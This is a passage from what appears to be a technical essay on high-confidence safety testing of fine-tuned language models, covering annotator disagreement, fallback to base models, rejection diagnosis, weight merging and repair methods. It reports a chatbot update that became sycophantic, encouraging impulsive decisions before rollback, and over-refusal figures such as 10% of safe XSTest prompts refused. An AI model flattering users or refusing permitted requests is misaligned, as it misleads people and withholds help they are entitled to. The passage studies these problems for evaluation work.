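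Much stricter limits are harder to test this way. In their main simulation, Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If only 0.5% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case developers cannot estimate a. The guarantee also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues say may be poor for rare failures. Exact binomial bounds on a and f would be safer.

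When harm is rare, having people review only the flagged responses may work better. In the example, the judge flags 90% of harmful responses, so a 1% limit on harm becomes a 0.9% limit on confirmed harm. By the same approximation, a 90% chance of passing requires about 2,900 judged responses, with people reviewing about 70 of them. The developers still need a reliable lower limit on the share of harmful responses the judge flags. They can estimate it from a separate collection of harmful responses, but these have to resemble the candidate's, and fine-tuning may change the kind of harm the judge has to detect.

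All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Feng and colleagues leave disagreement among the human annotators as an open problem.

### Limits that no model can meet together

A candidate can also fail because its limits conflict. Suppose the developers allow a model to comply with at most 1% of unsafe prompts and to refuse at most 5% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Suppose 8% of the prompts in each set are indistinguishable from prompts in the other, which could happen if one annotator labelled "How do I pick a lock?" safe and another labelled it unsafe. If the model refuses a share r of these ambiguous prompts, it refuses at least 8% × r of the safe set and complies with at least 8% × (1 − r) of the unsafe set. The two error rates add up to at least 8%, but the limits allow a total of only 6%, so no model can meet both.

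Every candidate therefore breaks at least one limit, so the procedure passes it with probability at most δ, however much data the developers collect. Dropping the limit on refusals would make it possible to meet the remaining limits, but a model that refuses everything could then pass.

A model may also be unable to meet the limits because it doesn't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones well enough. Pandit and colleagues tested two models on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones. By human judgement, the Safe RLHF model wrongly refused 29 safe prompts and failed to refuse 21 unsafe ones. Their own model did better, with 25 and 9 such errors, but it still refused 10% of the safe prompts, twice the limit in the example.

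Putting more weight on safety in training doesn't resolve the conflict. When Pandit and colleagues used a fixed penalty weight of 30 on harm, every response met their safety threshold, even for jailbreak prompts, but many responses became much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, responses to ordinary prompts changed little, but many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. The method of Hounie and colleagues can relax limits on individual examples in exchange for a penalty, but a model trained that way may still fail a test of the original limits. Developers have to loosen a limit, make the model better at distinguishing the prompts, or decide how it should treat the ambiguous ones.

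### What each remedy discards

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to keep only items on which all annotators agree, but this can remove a large share of the data. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for judging the behaviour of AI agents, three annotators labelled each item and all agreed on 165 of 243 items, so the filter would discard 32%. When training a cost model, cleaner labels may make this loss worthwhile, although the model will learn less about borderline cases.

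Filtering disputed items out of safety data undermines the test, because the guarantee then covers only the kind of responses that remain, and the discarded ones are often the difficult cases that developers most need to check. In the example with borderline responses, filtering lowered the measured harm rate from 1.70% with one annotator to 0.56%. Removing inconsistent annotators instead keeps the hard cases but discards some people's views entirely. Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that would identify these annotators in advance, and they leave open whether removing them improves reward models.

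Relabelling lets a project keep disputed items. For *AURA-Eval*, reviewers settled the remaining disagreements and recorded their decisions separately from the original labels. Only 8 of the 251 sampled items had to be dropped. However, relabelling takes more work, and the final label reflects the reviewers' standards. Safe RLHF's researchers accepted a batch of labels if they agreed with at least 90% of the ones they checked. They did not require 100% agreement, partly because this could impose their own biases. A project that keeps only the final label also loses the record of the dispute.

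A clearer policy can prevent some disagreement between annotators. To find the causes, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels in DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations, each labelled by 123 people. The model predicts the label from concepts in the conversation, such as a mention of weapons or a refusal, so researchers can see which concepts matter to each annotator. Some annotators had judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply alone, which better instructions could correct. Others considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without refusing, which the policy didn't clearly cover.

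More detailed policies seem to help language models in particular. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models that read the same detailed policy agreed unanimously more often than three human annotators did, in all three harm categories tested. Some of the human errors came from assigning a conversation to a related category instead of applying the definition provided. But models can agree and still be wrong, and a precise policy excludes any reasonable interpretations its writers reject. The three psychiatrists also disagreed despite using a shared rubric.

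Combining several judges reduces errors that they make independently. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) considers how often a judge changes its verdict on a clear case after a change that should not matter. If three judges each do this independently 10% of the time, their majority verdict changes at most 3% of the time. This limit doesn't hold if the judges share weaknesses, as models with similar training data may.

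When annotators disagree because they hold different values, developers can include the disagreement in the harm measure, for example by defining a response's harm as the share of annotators who would flag it. Assigning one randomly chosen annotator to each response gives an unbiased estimate of the average harm, so the usual safety test still applies. This approach no longer assumes a single correct label, and the average can hide a group that considers many of the responses harmful. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES flagged some responses that the majority considered safe.

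A separate limit for each group would protect those views, but it would require more labels and make it harder for a candidate to pass every test. It could also bring back the problem of incompatible limits. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may want the chatbot to direct a suicidal user to emergency services immediately, while one who prioritises engagement may consider an abrupt referral harmful. If the limits are strict enough, no candidate can satisfy both, and the developers will have to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

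## Falling back to the base model

When the candidate model is rejected, the usual fallback is the base model, which the procedure has not tested. If the base model exceeds the constraint's limit, deploying it exposes users to the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

### What the guarantee covers after a rejection

Because g(NSF) is defined as 0, a rejection counts as safe whatever the developers deploy next. Chittepu and colleagues leave the choice of what to deploy to the practitioner. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues call the existing method the baseline solution and do not assume that the algorithm could return it. The baseline could be a doctor's judgement or an old set of rules, and the algorithm never checks it against the constraint.

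There is a reasonable argument for this. The run did not create the base model's faults, and without the run users would have had the same model anyway. On this reading, the guarantee limits the chance that the run introduces a model over the limit. But users are exposed to whatever model the developers deploy, including one that was there before. If the base model is over the limit and the developers always revert to it, then

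chance of deploying a model over the limit = 1 − chance that a safe candidate passes

and δ puts no cap on this figure.

A stricter test can then leave users worse off. The earlier candidate has a true average harm score of −0.30, with a standard deviation of 5, so it is safe under the threshold of 0. If the base model averages +2, rejecting this candidate leaves a harmful model in place. The table shows how often the test does this.

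| δ | 250 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 76% | 40% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 67% | 7% |

With 1,000 prompts, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected harm score of the deployed model from about +0.3 to +1.2.

Developers may well be in this position, because they often fine-tune a model to make it less harmful. The Qwen model described earlier had an average harm score of about 0 after basic instruction training, so it would fail any of the stricter thresholds, from −4 to −12, that Chittepu and colleagues tried on Llama. If the run instead teaches mathematics to a model with thorough safety training, the base model may be well within the limit, and the test is mainly needed to catch damage from the new training.

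### Testing the fallback too

The most direct remedy is to test the base model as well, with its own share of δ. Suppose the developers want at most a 10% chance of deploying a model over the limit. They can test the candidate and the base model with δ = 0.05 each, and revert to the base model only if it passes. An unsafe model can then reach users only if it wrongly passes its test, and the chance of that happening in either test is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

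By the sample-size formula, lowering the candidate's allowed error probability from 0.1 to 0.05 requires about 30% more safety data. An uneven split, with 0.09 for the candidate and 0.01 for the base model, requires only about 5% more data for the candidate. The base model needs about twice as much data as it would at 0.1 with the same margin, but the developers can collect it before the run. They can then use the result for every later run with the same fallback, as long as users' prompts stay similar.

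Both tests can use the same prompts, since adding the two error probabilities does not require the tests to be independent. But if the developers test the base model first and adjust the training in response, the safety data has influenced the candidate. They should either use separate prompts or run both tests after training.

If the developers test the base model separately before the run, everyone knows in advance what a rejection would mean. The test can have three results if they also compute a lower bound. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.05 for each bound, the allowance for chance is 0.13. A base model with an observed average below −0.13 passes, and one above +0.13 is almost certainly over the limit. Between those values, the result is inconclusive.

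For the undecided cases, a weaker standard mentioned in the 2017 preprint might help. Under this standard, an algorithm could return a solution as long as a third party with the same data could not show with high confidence that it breaks the limit, so nobody could prove negligence. Thomas and colleagues did not find the guarantees of such weak variants satisfying for new solutions. The standard seems more defensible as a rule for keeping a model already in service, provided nobody describes the model as having passed. They also argue that too little data is no excuse for going straight back to methods without guarantees. An untested base model may well come from such a method.

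### If the base model fails

Developers whose base model fails its test still have several choices, and none of them is free.

Developers can return to an older version that once passed the safety test. That test had a chance of error and covered the prompts users were sending at the time. The cost model and the threshold may also have changed since. Retesting the older version on current prompts, with the current cost model and threshold, fixes these problems except for the chance of error. The new test takes little effort when a cost model does the scoring.

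The developers could also restrict the service. In the earlier example, jailbreak attempts averaging +20 made up 3% of prompts and raised the overall average to +0.12, slightly over the threshold of 0. A filter that catches half of the attempts and replaces the answer with a refusal scoring −1 would bring the average down to −0.20. However, the base model with a filter is a new system, so the developers have to test the two together. Real filters also block some harmless requests, which makes the service less useful.

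Deploying nothing is the only choice that makes g(NSF) = 0 nearly literally true, because a model that is switched off gives no harmful responses. This is easy for a product that has not launched. If people already rely on the product, switching it off also takes away all the helpful responses, and some users will move to services that may be less safe.

### Limits relative to the base model

Another option is to replace the absolute constraint, which requires harm to be below a fixed threshold τ, with a relative one, which requires the candidate to be no more harmful than the current model. The relative constraint subtracts the current model's score on each prompt from the candidate's. For the current model, every difference is zero, so g is 0 and going back to that model satisfies the constraint by construction.

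The UMass tutorial shows that, with yes/no labels, replacing the current model's label with a constant p turns the constraint into an absolute limit on the harm rate. The base model is then no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, because its g becomes its harm rate minus p, which can be positive.

This explains why the convention looks natural in some of the early work. In Thomas and colleagues' diabetes example, the limit on low blood sugar is relative to the doctor's existing range of doses. If the algorithm finds nothing, the patient keeps that range, so by definition nothing has got worse, though the patient may still have low blood sugar too often. HC-RLHF keeps the convention but uses an absolute threshold, so g(NSF) = 0 now assumes that the base model meets that threshold.

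Under a relative constraint, a candidate exactly as harmful as the base model has no margin, so it passes only with probability δ. If δ = 0.1 and fine-tuning improves a model's mathematics but leaves its safety unchanged, the test will reject the result nine times out of ten, however much data the test uses. Developers who want to accept such candidates have to allow a small increase in harm.

Suppose the base model and the candidate each give harmful responses to 2% of prompts, and half of those prompts are the same for both. With an allowance of 0.5 percentage points and δ = 0.1, the candidate needs to be tested on about 5,300 prompts to have a 90% chance of passing. If the developers compare each new version with the one before it, the allowances can add up. Ten updates that each use the full allowance would raise the harm rate from 2% to 7%, even if every test result were correct. Comparing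 every candidate with the same original model prevents this drift.

Training can also include comparisons with earlier versions of the model. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models do not explicitly verify whether an update produced a better model. It proposes measuring the improvement after an update and using the result to gate or correct the training signal. This may produce better candidates, but it would not replace a test on held-out data.

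Using both kinds of limit is probably sensible for most developers. The relative limit catches damage from the fine-tuning run, and the absolute limit, when applied to the base model too, shows whether that model is an acceptable fallback.

### A relative guarantee from preferences alone

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) introduces POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), an algorithm that gives a relative guarantee using only a set of preference comparisons. The user picks any initial policy and a confidence level 1 − δ, and the probability that POSTPI returns a policy that performs worse than the initial one is at most δ.

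"Worse" here means worse on the true reward behind people's preferences, which nobody observes. A guarantee about that reward is stronger than HC-RLHF's, which covers the scores of a learned cost model and does not account for that model's errors.

A relative guarantee also suits preference data. Scores learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, which cancels out when one policy's score is subtracted from another's. The initial policy is again a valid fallback because it cannot perform worse than itself.

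POSTPI, however, protects performance, so it guards against harm only to the extent that the preferences penalise harm. If annotators preferred a well-organised plan for a crime to a refusal, a policy that gives more such plans would count as an improvement. Tse and colleagues support the guarantee with theory and with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control tasks. Those experiments do not show how much preference data a language model would need.

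### Running the best approved policy

The fallback does not have to remain the original model forever. Thomas and colleagues described an algorithm in 2015 that replaces it whenever something better passes. They named it Daedalus, after the mythological inventor who urged his son Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats these steps:

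1. Run the policy on the list that it expects to perform best, and record a fixed number of new attempts at the task.
2. Put a fifth of the new data into the training set and the rest into the test set.
3. Search for a candidate with the training data and run the safety test.
4. Add the candidate to the list if it passes and its predicted performance is better than that of every policy already there.

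After a rejection, the list of approved policies stays the same, and the best policy on it keeps running. Running it supplies data for the next attempt. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of rounds.

The experiments used a variant that kept old test data after approving a policy, which makes the guarantee less exact. In Mountain Car, the simulated car problem, a single run of the basic procedure with 200 attempts reached an average performance of about 0.6 out of 1. The step-by-step version reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of attempts, using the t-test or the bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues attribute the gain to each approved policy collecting data from a better region of the search, which made it easier to show that still better policies were safe.

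Wrong approvals occurred in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car, below the permitted 5%, and never in a small grid puzzle or a simulation of online advertising built from real company data. Each advertising curve is an average of only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

The initial policy goes on the list without a test. The minimum is an estimate of that policy's performance, so if the estimate is slightly too high, the initial policy performs below the minimum and falling back to it violates the constraint. Measuring the candidate and the initial policy side by side would avoid this.

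Under the same scheme, a language model's fallback would be the best version approved so far. Ordinary use would also supply fresh prompts from the population the guarantee is supposed to cover, if the developers are allowed to use them. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) describes earlier reinforcement learning methods that fall back to a baseline only where uncertainty is high.

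### What companies do

The best documented return to an earlier model is OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

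The update had passed its checks, so this was not a case of NSF. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The update would presumably have passed a high-confidence test of the same harms too.

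The earlier version had not passed a sycophancy test either, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior" and says the company was testing further fixes. OpenAI therefore judged the fallback from experience, and only as better than the update. Neither account gives a numerical threshold or a confidence level for the decision to launch the update or to reverse it.

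Companies that let customers fine-tune models on their servers have something closer to a safety test. Microsoft evaluates each model fine-tuned on its Azure service before the customer can deploy it. The evaluation simulates conversations and looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft's announcement says the customer cannot deploy a model that gives harmful output "above an acceptable rate", but it includes no number or confidence level for that rate. If a model is rejected, Microsoft names the categories of harm it found, and the customer may change the training data or the intended use and submit the job again.

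Here the provider decides whether the model may run, and the customer decides what to do instead. The customer also gets more information than an NSF result provides. But the provider might require evidence of harm to block a model, whereas a Seldonian test requires evidence of safety to accept one. A rule that blocks a model only when measured harm exceeds the limit can let harmful models through when there is little data. With fifty simulated conversations, a model that gives harmful responses 3% of the time has a 22% chance of producing none and passing. A Seldonian test with a 1% limit would reject every model on so few conversations.

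OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its developer page *Safety checks*, which doesn't state a confidence level. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model based on GPT-4.1 mini had failed these checks. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same settings and random seed, but the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and that rejected jobs could be retried after a day or two. This is only one report, but it suggests that a change in the evaluation, rather than in the customer's data, can cause a rejection.

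### The cost of staying with the base model

Reverting always gives up the improvement that the run was meant to produce. In the diabetes simulations, Thomas and colleagues report that their algorithm could safely improve on the doctor's range with three to six months of data. A patient would keep the existing range while those data accumulate, and would go without the improvement for those months even if the existing treatment is acceptable.

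Falling back is worse when the base model has known faults. The Qwen model gave harmful responses to about 45% of the test prompts before safety training and about 7% afterwards, according to its cost model. Under an absolute limit of 5%, a sound test would almost certainly reject the trained version. Reverting would restore a model that gives harmful responses more than six times as often. A relative test comparing the two versions on a few hundred prompts would easily show that the trained version was safer.

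If the candidate and the base model both break an absolute limit, that limit should not decide which one to deploy. Developers who have to keep a service running should deploy the less harmful model and record openly that neither met the limit. Saying that the deployed model passed would make the guarantee meaningless, and it would be just as dishonest to treat the base model as safe because it came first.

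The base model has a history of use, an advantage that test scores don't capture. Months of use can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, as two days of use did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. A candidate with the same average harm score may still have undiscovered faults. This is a good reason to prefer the base model when the scores are close, but a weak one when the base model is clearly worse.

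How quickly developers can correct each mistake also matters. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because users noticed the change. A rejected improvement usually stays unavailable until the next run, and users do not complain about its absence because they have never used it. If the base model gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts and the rejected candidate would have done so for 0.5%, every million prompts answered in the meantime produce 15,000 additional harmful responses. However, slow or hidden harms may not lead to the complaints that would trigger a rollback, so developers cannot count on undoing a bad release quickly.

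## Finding the cause of a rejection and changing the next run

Developers who revert to the base model usually still want the improvement, so they have to change something and fine-tune again. The right change depends on why the candidate failed, but the standard algorithm returns NSF without a reason. UMass lists this as an open problem and suggests that an algorithm might report that it needs a certain amount of extra data or that the constraints conflict. For now, developers have to work out the likely cause from the run's scores.

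### Reading the scores behind a rejection

Three numbers are enough for a first diagnosis: the candidate's average harm on the candidate data, its average harm on the safety data, and the half-width, which is the allowance for chance that the test adds to the safety average.

1. Compare the two averages. If harm is higher on the safety data by much more than chance would explain, the training estimate did not carry over to new prompts.
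2. Subtract the half-width from the safety average to get a lower bound on harm. If it is above the threshold, the candidate is very probably too harmful, and more safety data will only make rejection more certain.
3. If the averages agree and the threshold lies between the lower and upper bounds, the test could not tell whether the candidate was safe. The next run needs more safety data or a less harmful candidate.

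This diagnosis carries no guarantee of its own, and it uses up the safety data, so the next test needs fresh prompts.

The table shows the procedure applied to three rejected runs. Each has a threshold of 0, 4,000 safety prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1. The last three values give a half-width of about 0.10.

| Run | Average on candidate data | Average on safety data | Lower and upper bounds | Likely cause |
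|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 to +0.05 | Too little data for so small a margin |
| B | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.70 to +0.90 | Candidate too harmful |
| C | −1.0 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.12 | Training estimate did not carry over |

If the average in Run A stayed at −0.05, about 16,400 prompts would shrink the half-width to 0.05, and the candidate would just pass. But a candidate whose true average is −0.05 has only an even chance of passing with that many prompts, and a 90% chance takes about 65,700. The true average could also be above 0, and then more data would not help. Making the candidate slightly safer usually takes less effort, since one with a true average of −0.20 would pass about 90% of the time with the original 4,000 prompts.

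**Run B.** Before changing the training, the developers should read a sample of the highest-scoring responses, because a cost model that reacts to alarming words would produce the same pattern. If the responses really are harmful, the training record may show why. If harm was still falling when training stopped, a longer run may be enough. If harm had levelled off while the penalty weight λ kept rising, it may not be possible to meet the limit with this model and data. If there are several limits, the developers can also test earlier versions of the model on the candidate data. If every version that meets one limit breaks another, the limits may conflict.

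When the limit is reachable, a stricter training constraint or more safety examples may lower the harm. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested adding safety examples when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions. Raising the number of safety examples from 100 to 1,000 lowered the harmfulness score on one benchmark from 18.9 to 12.5. The score on the medical task fell only slightly, from 78.3 to 78.1.

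In **Run C**, the candidate looked very safe in training but then was almost exactly at the threshold. If the candidate-data average also comes from 4,000 prompts, chance would produce a gap of around 0.11, but the actual gap is 1.02. Thomas and colleagues attribute such failures in their 2015 algorithm to overfitting when data are scarce.

Overfitting is one possible explanation, and a difference between the two sets of prompts is another. For example, the safety prompts may be newer and contain more jailbreak attempts, or the developers may have used a different system prompt during training. To separate these causes, the developers can score the finished model on candidate prompts left out of training. An average near 0 on those prompts points to overfitting, which the developers can reduce with more varied prompts, fewer training steps or a model that stays closer to the base. An average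 near −1.0 means the model generalises well to prompts like those it trained on, so the developers should look for a difference in the prompts or the settings.

### When the labels may be at fault

Label problems can cause any of these patterns. The sign is that failures are concentrated among responses on which annotators disagree. Suppose a candidate averages +0.10 on the safety data, and three people then label a random sample of its responses and disagree on a tenth of them. If the disputed responses average +4.6 and the others average −0.40, the candidate fails only because of responses whose harm is in doubt.

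Disagreement among labellers is a reason to investigate the labels, but it doesn't prove they are wrong. Incomplete instructions for something dangerous, for example, may be both harmful and hard to agree on. Labelling the base model's responses to the same prompts can help show whether fine-tuning caused the problem. If labellers dispute those responses just as often and the scores are just as high, it probably didn't. Clarifying the policy or relabelling the disputed responses would then help more than retraining.

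### Mixing the candidate with the base model

For a candidate that overfits or is too harmful, an obvious change is to stay closer to a base model that is known to be safer. Thomas and colleagues do this with a mixed policy:

απ + (1 − α)π₀

Here π₀ gives the initial policy's probability of each action, π gives the new policy's, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes some action 40% of the time, the mixed policy takes it between 20% and 70% of the time, whatever π is. A small α limits how much the search can overfit to noise in the training data, but it also rules out large improvements.

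The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. For each value of α, it divides the training data into up to 20 parts, searches for the best policy on all but one part, and evaluates the resulting mixture on the part left out. If it predicts that the mixture will pass the safety test, the score is the mixture's predicted performance. Otherwise, the score is its predicted lower bound. The algorithm repeats this for every part and averages the scores. It then uses the α with the best average to search again on all the training data. The guarantee is unaffected because none of these steps use the safety data.

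In Mountain Car, this restriction more than halved the data that the assumption-free bound needed. The benefit came early, when data were scarce, so Thomas and colleagues switched cross-validation off once a first policy had passed. Keeping it on took much more computing time and produced little further improvement.

The simplest equivalent for a language model is to send a random share α of prompts to the candidate and the rest to the base model. Average harm is then exactly α times the candidate's average plus (1 − α) times the base model's. If the base model averages −1.0 and run B's candidate averages +0.8, sending 40% of prompts to the candidate gives 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.28, which would nearly always pass with 4,000 prompts. But the candidate would be just as harmful on the prompts it received, and users would get only 40% of the gain in helpfulness. Because a limit on average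 harm permits this, it would be wise to add a limit on severe responses before trying it.

### Interpolating the weights

Developers can also average the two models' weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_base + αθ_tuned

This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. One fine-tuning run is enough for every value of α, whereas cross-validation would require a new run for each part of the data. Harm and usefulness may not change linearly with α, so the trade-off can be better or worse than when prompts are split between the two models.

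Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, measured it for three safety-trained models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use, and tried α from 0.1 to 0.9. They used an automatic classifier to judge how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful instructions. Fine-tuning raised this rate in every case. Harm and task performance changed smoothly between the fine-tuned and base models, and some intermediate models were nearly as safe as the base while performing at least as well as the fine-tuned model. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, helped only slightly.

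These results apply to a candidate like the one from run C, if the base model is safe. They are weaker evidence about harmful training data or jailbreaks, which Farn and colleagues did not test. Farn and colleagues also chose α by task performance alone, which did not ensure that the chosen model met a safety limit.

A rule for a safety-constrained run would instead take the largest α whose estimated harm is low enough. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses a similar rule to mix in a model trained to resist attacks, but it limits the loss of accuracy instead of the harm. It takes the largest share of that model that keeps accuracy on a commonsense test within 0.05 of the original model's. That share was 0.2 or 0.3. Developers can apply their rule to held-out candidate prompts and require a margin of several half-widths.

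Moving toward the base model helps only if the base model is safer. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the pretrained models they came from. As the pretrained share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell and then settled near the pretrained models' level, at roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

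A merged model needs its own safety test, even if the base model and the candidate have each passed. A network's responses are not a linear function of its weights, so a model halfway between two safe models could in principle be less safe than both. The paper's measurements broadly fit its claim that any such merge is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model, but averaging weights does not guarantee this. Trying all nine values of α on the safety data would amount to nine tests, so the developers should choose one value beforehand.

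Restoring safety by correcting the weights can also reduce task accuracy. *TRACE* (2026) examines services that fine-tune models for many customers and repair each model with the same strength of correction. One existing method, RESTA, adds a safety correction to the fine-tuned weights. Increasing its strength raised the safety rate of a model trained on harmful data from 10.5% to 74.4%, but cut the task accuracy of another customer's model, trained on harmless data, from 50.4% to 6.3%. TRACE's own learned correction reached a 99.7% safety rate and kept the accuracy at 50.4%. With older methods, a provider should choose the strength separately for each model. *SafeMERGE* limits the loss of accuracy by merging only the layers in which safety has deteriorated.

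### Labelling only the disagreements

A candidate like run A's may need tens of thousands more scores, which is a problem when people have to provide them. If the limit is relative to the base model, far fewer may be enough. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that when two models give the same output, they make the same error or none, so that input adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. If they disagree on 0.4% of inputs, their error rates can differ by at most 0.4 percentage points.

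The resulting procedure, DISCERN, runs both models on a stream of inputs and works in two stages.

1. It computes an upper bound on the rate of disagreement, which requires no labels. If the bound is below the allowed increase in errors, it certifies the update.
2. Otherwise it asks for labels on a random sample of the disagreements. It gives each labelled case more weight the less likely that case was to be sampled, which keeps the estimated difference unbiased.

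DISCERN certifies the update when the upper bound on the difference is below the allowance, and raises an alarm when the lower bound is above zero. An alarm, unlike NSF, is therefore evidence that the update is worse. The bounds remain valid however often they are checked, so the developers can stop as soon as either result appears. They must decide whether to request a label for a case before knowing anything about its outcome. Choosing cases because users complained about them, for example, would bias the estimate.

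Balachandran tested the procedure on 785 pairs of models, mostly classifiers, with known error rates. With an allowance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the models disagreed too often for that, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when every input was labelled. In the main experiments, DISCERN detected 651 of 660 updates that raised the error rate by at least two percentage points, within 5,000 inputs each, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

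The experiments included 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but these models only classified text. DISCERN's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended responses scored by a judge. It would also save little work on them, because two chat models rarely give identical answers, so almost every prompt would count as a disagreement. DISCERN is therefore better suited to updating a moderation filter than a chat model.

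### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Mixing and interpolation produce a new model that developers then have to test. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a region of possible models before the update.

1. They start from a model that already meets the limit and give each adjustable weight an interval around its current value. Together the intervals form a box of possible models.
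2. For each test example, they calculate a range that contains the output of every model in the box. This gives a worst-case score for the example.
3. They widen the intervals as far as they can while the average worst-case score stays within the limit. A statistical allowance accounts for the finite number of examples.
4. After fine-tuning, they move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

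Every model in the box then meets the limit with the chosen confidence, regardless of the new training data or algorithm. Developers can make any number of updates within the box without a new safety test, as long as the population of inputs stays the same. The final certificate should use examples that were not used to shape the box, for the same reason that a candidate needs separate safety data.

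The method cannot repair a base model that is already over the limit, because the box has to contain that model. It also works less well on large networks, because the calculated output range grows looser with each layer. The early layers of a deep network may therefore get intervals too narrow for those layers to change much.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore worked with small image networks and with classifiers trained on top of frozen networks, including language models that turn text into numbers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned hate-speech classifiers on new datasets and obtained useful lower limits on the classifiers' accuracy on the original dataset. The certificates covered classification accuracy, not harm in generated text, so they cannot yet replace the safety test for a chat model.

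### Repairing the model after fine-tuning

If a rejected candidate is good at its task, developers may prefer to repair it rather than train another. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library for such repairs and compares what each type requires. Editing the weights requires the fine-tuned model and safe reference models. Retraining with a safety term requires the original training data and hours of computing. Unlearning requires examples of the behaviour to remove, so developers must be able to specify the harm. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) presents one method of editing the weights. The method finds a direction in the base model's internal activity associated with refusing and builds it into the fine-tuned weights, without further training.

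*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, with 3–4% as many parameters as the model, that scores each prompt for danger based on the model's internal activity. Prompts that score above a cut-off get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest. A second network generates the side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's internal activity on 50 sample prompts. This takes less than a minute, and developers do not have to train a new filter for each candidate.

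They tested this on Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on 12 tasks that the generating network had not seen. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the fine-tuned versions responded harmfully to an average of 19–31% of harmful prompts. With the side network, the rate was below 1% for every version. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. Accuracy fell more on some tasks, such as classifying news articles, where Llama went from 94.1% to 90.6%.

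The repair depends on the generating network's training data. When Aliev and colleagues removed the instruction-following datasets from that training, the rate of harmful responses on four of the Llama tasks rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. A candidate fine-tuned on a kind of data missing from that training might be similarly less protected. The side network also checks only the prompt, so it cannot detect a harmful response to a request that looks harmless.

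HyperSafe has no formal guarantee. On one benchmark, the repaired Llama models gave no harmful responses to 520 prompts. Even if those prompts were a random sample of attacks, the exact 95% upper bound on any one model's harmful-response rate would be about 0.6%, and real attackers may use different methods. As with any filter, developers who want a guarantee have to run the safety test on the model and its side network together.

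That test should include a limit on refusing safe requests. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) varied the cut-off for a similar monitor on three models. Stricter blocking consistently reduced harmful responses, but very strict settings could sharply increase refusals of harmless requests even when little harm remained to prevent. Developers should therefore choose the cut-off using the candidate data, considering both error rates, and keep it fixed for the test.

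## Testing again without losing the guarantee

Whatever the developers change after a rejection, the next candidate also has to pass the safety test. Each extra test is another chance for an unsafe model to pass, so δ bounds the probability of accepting an unsafe model across all attempts only if the developers plan for repeated testing.

### Retrying until something passes

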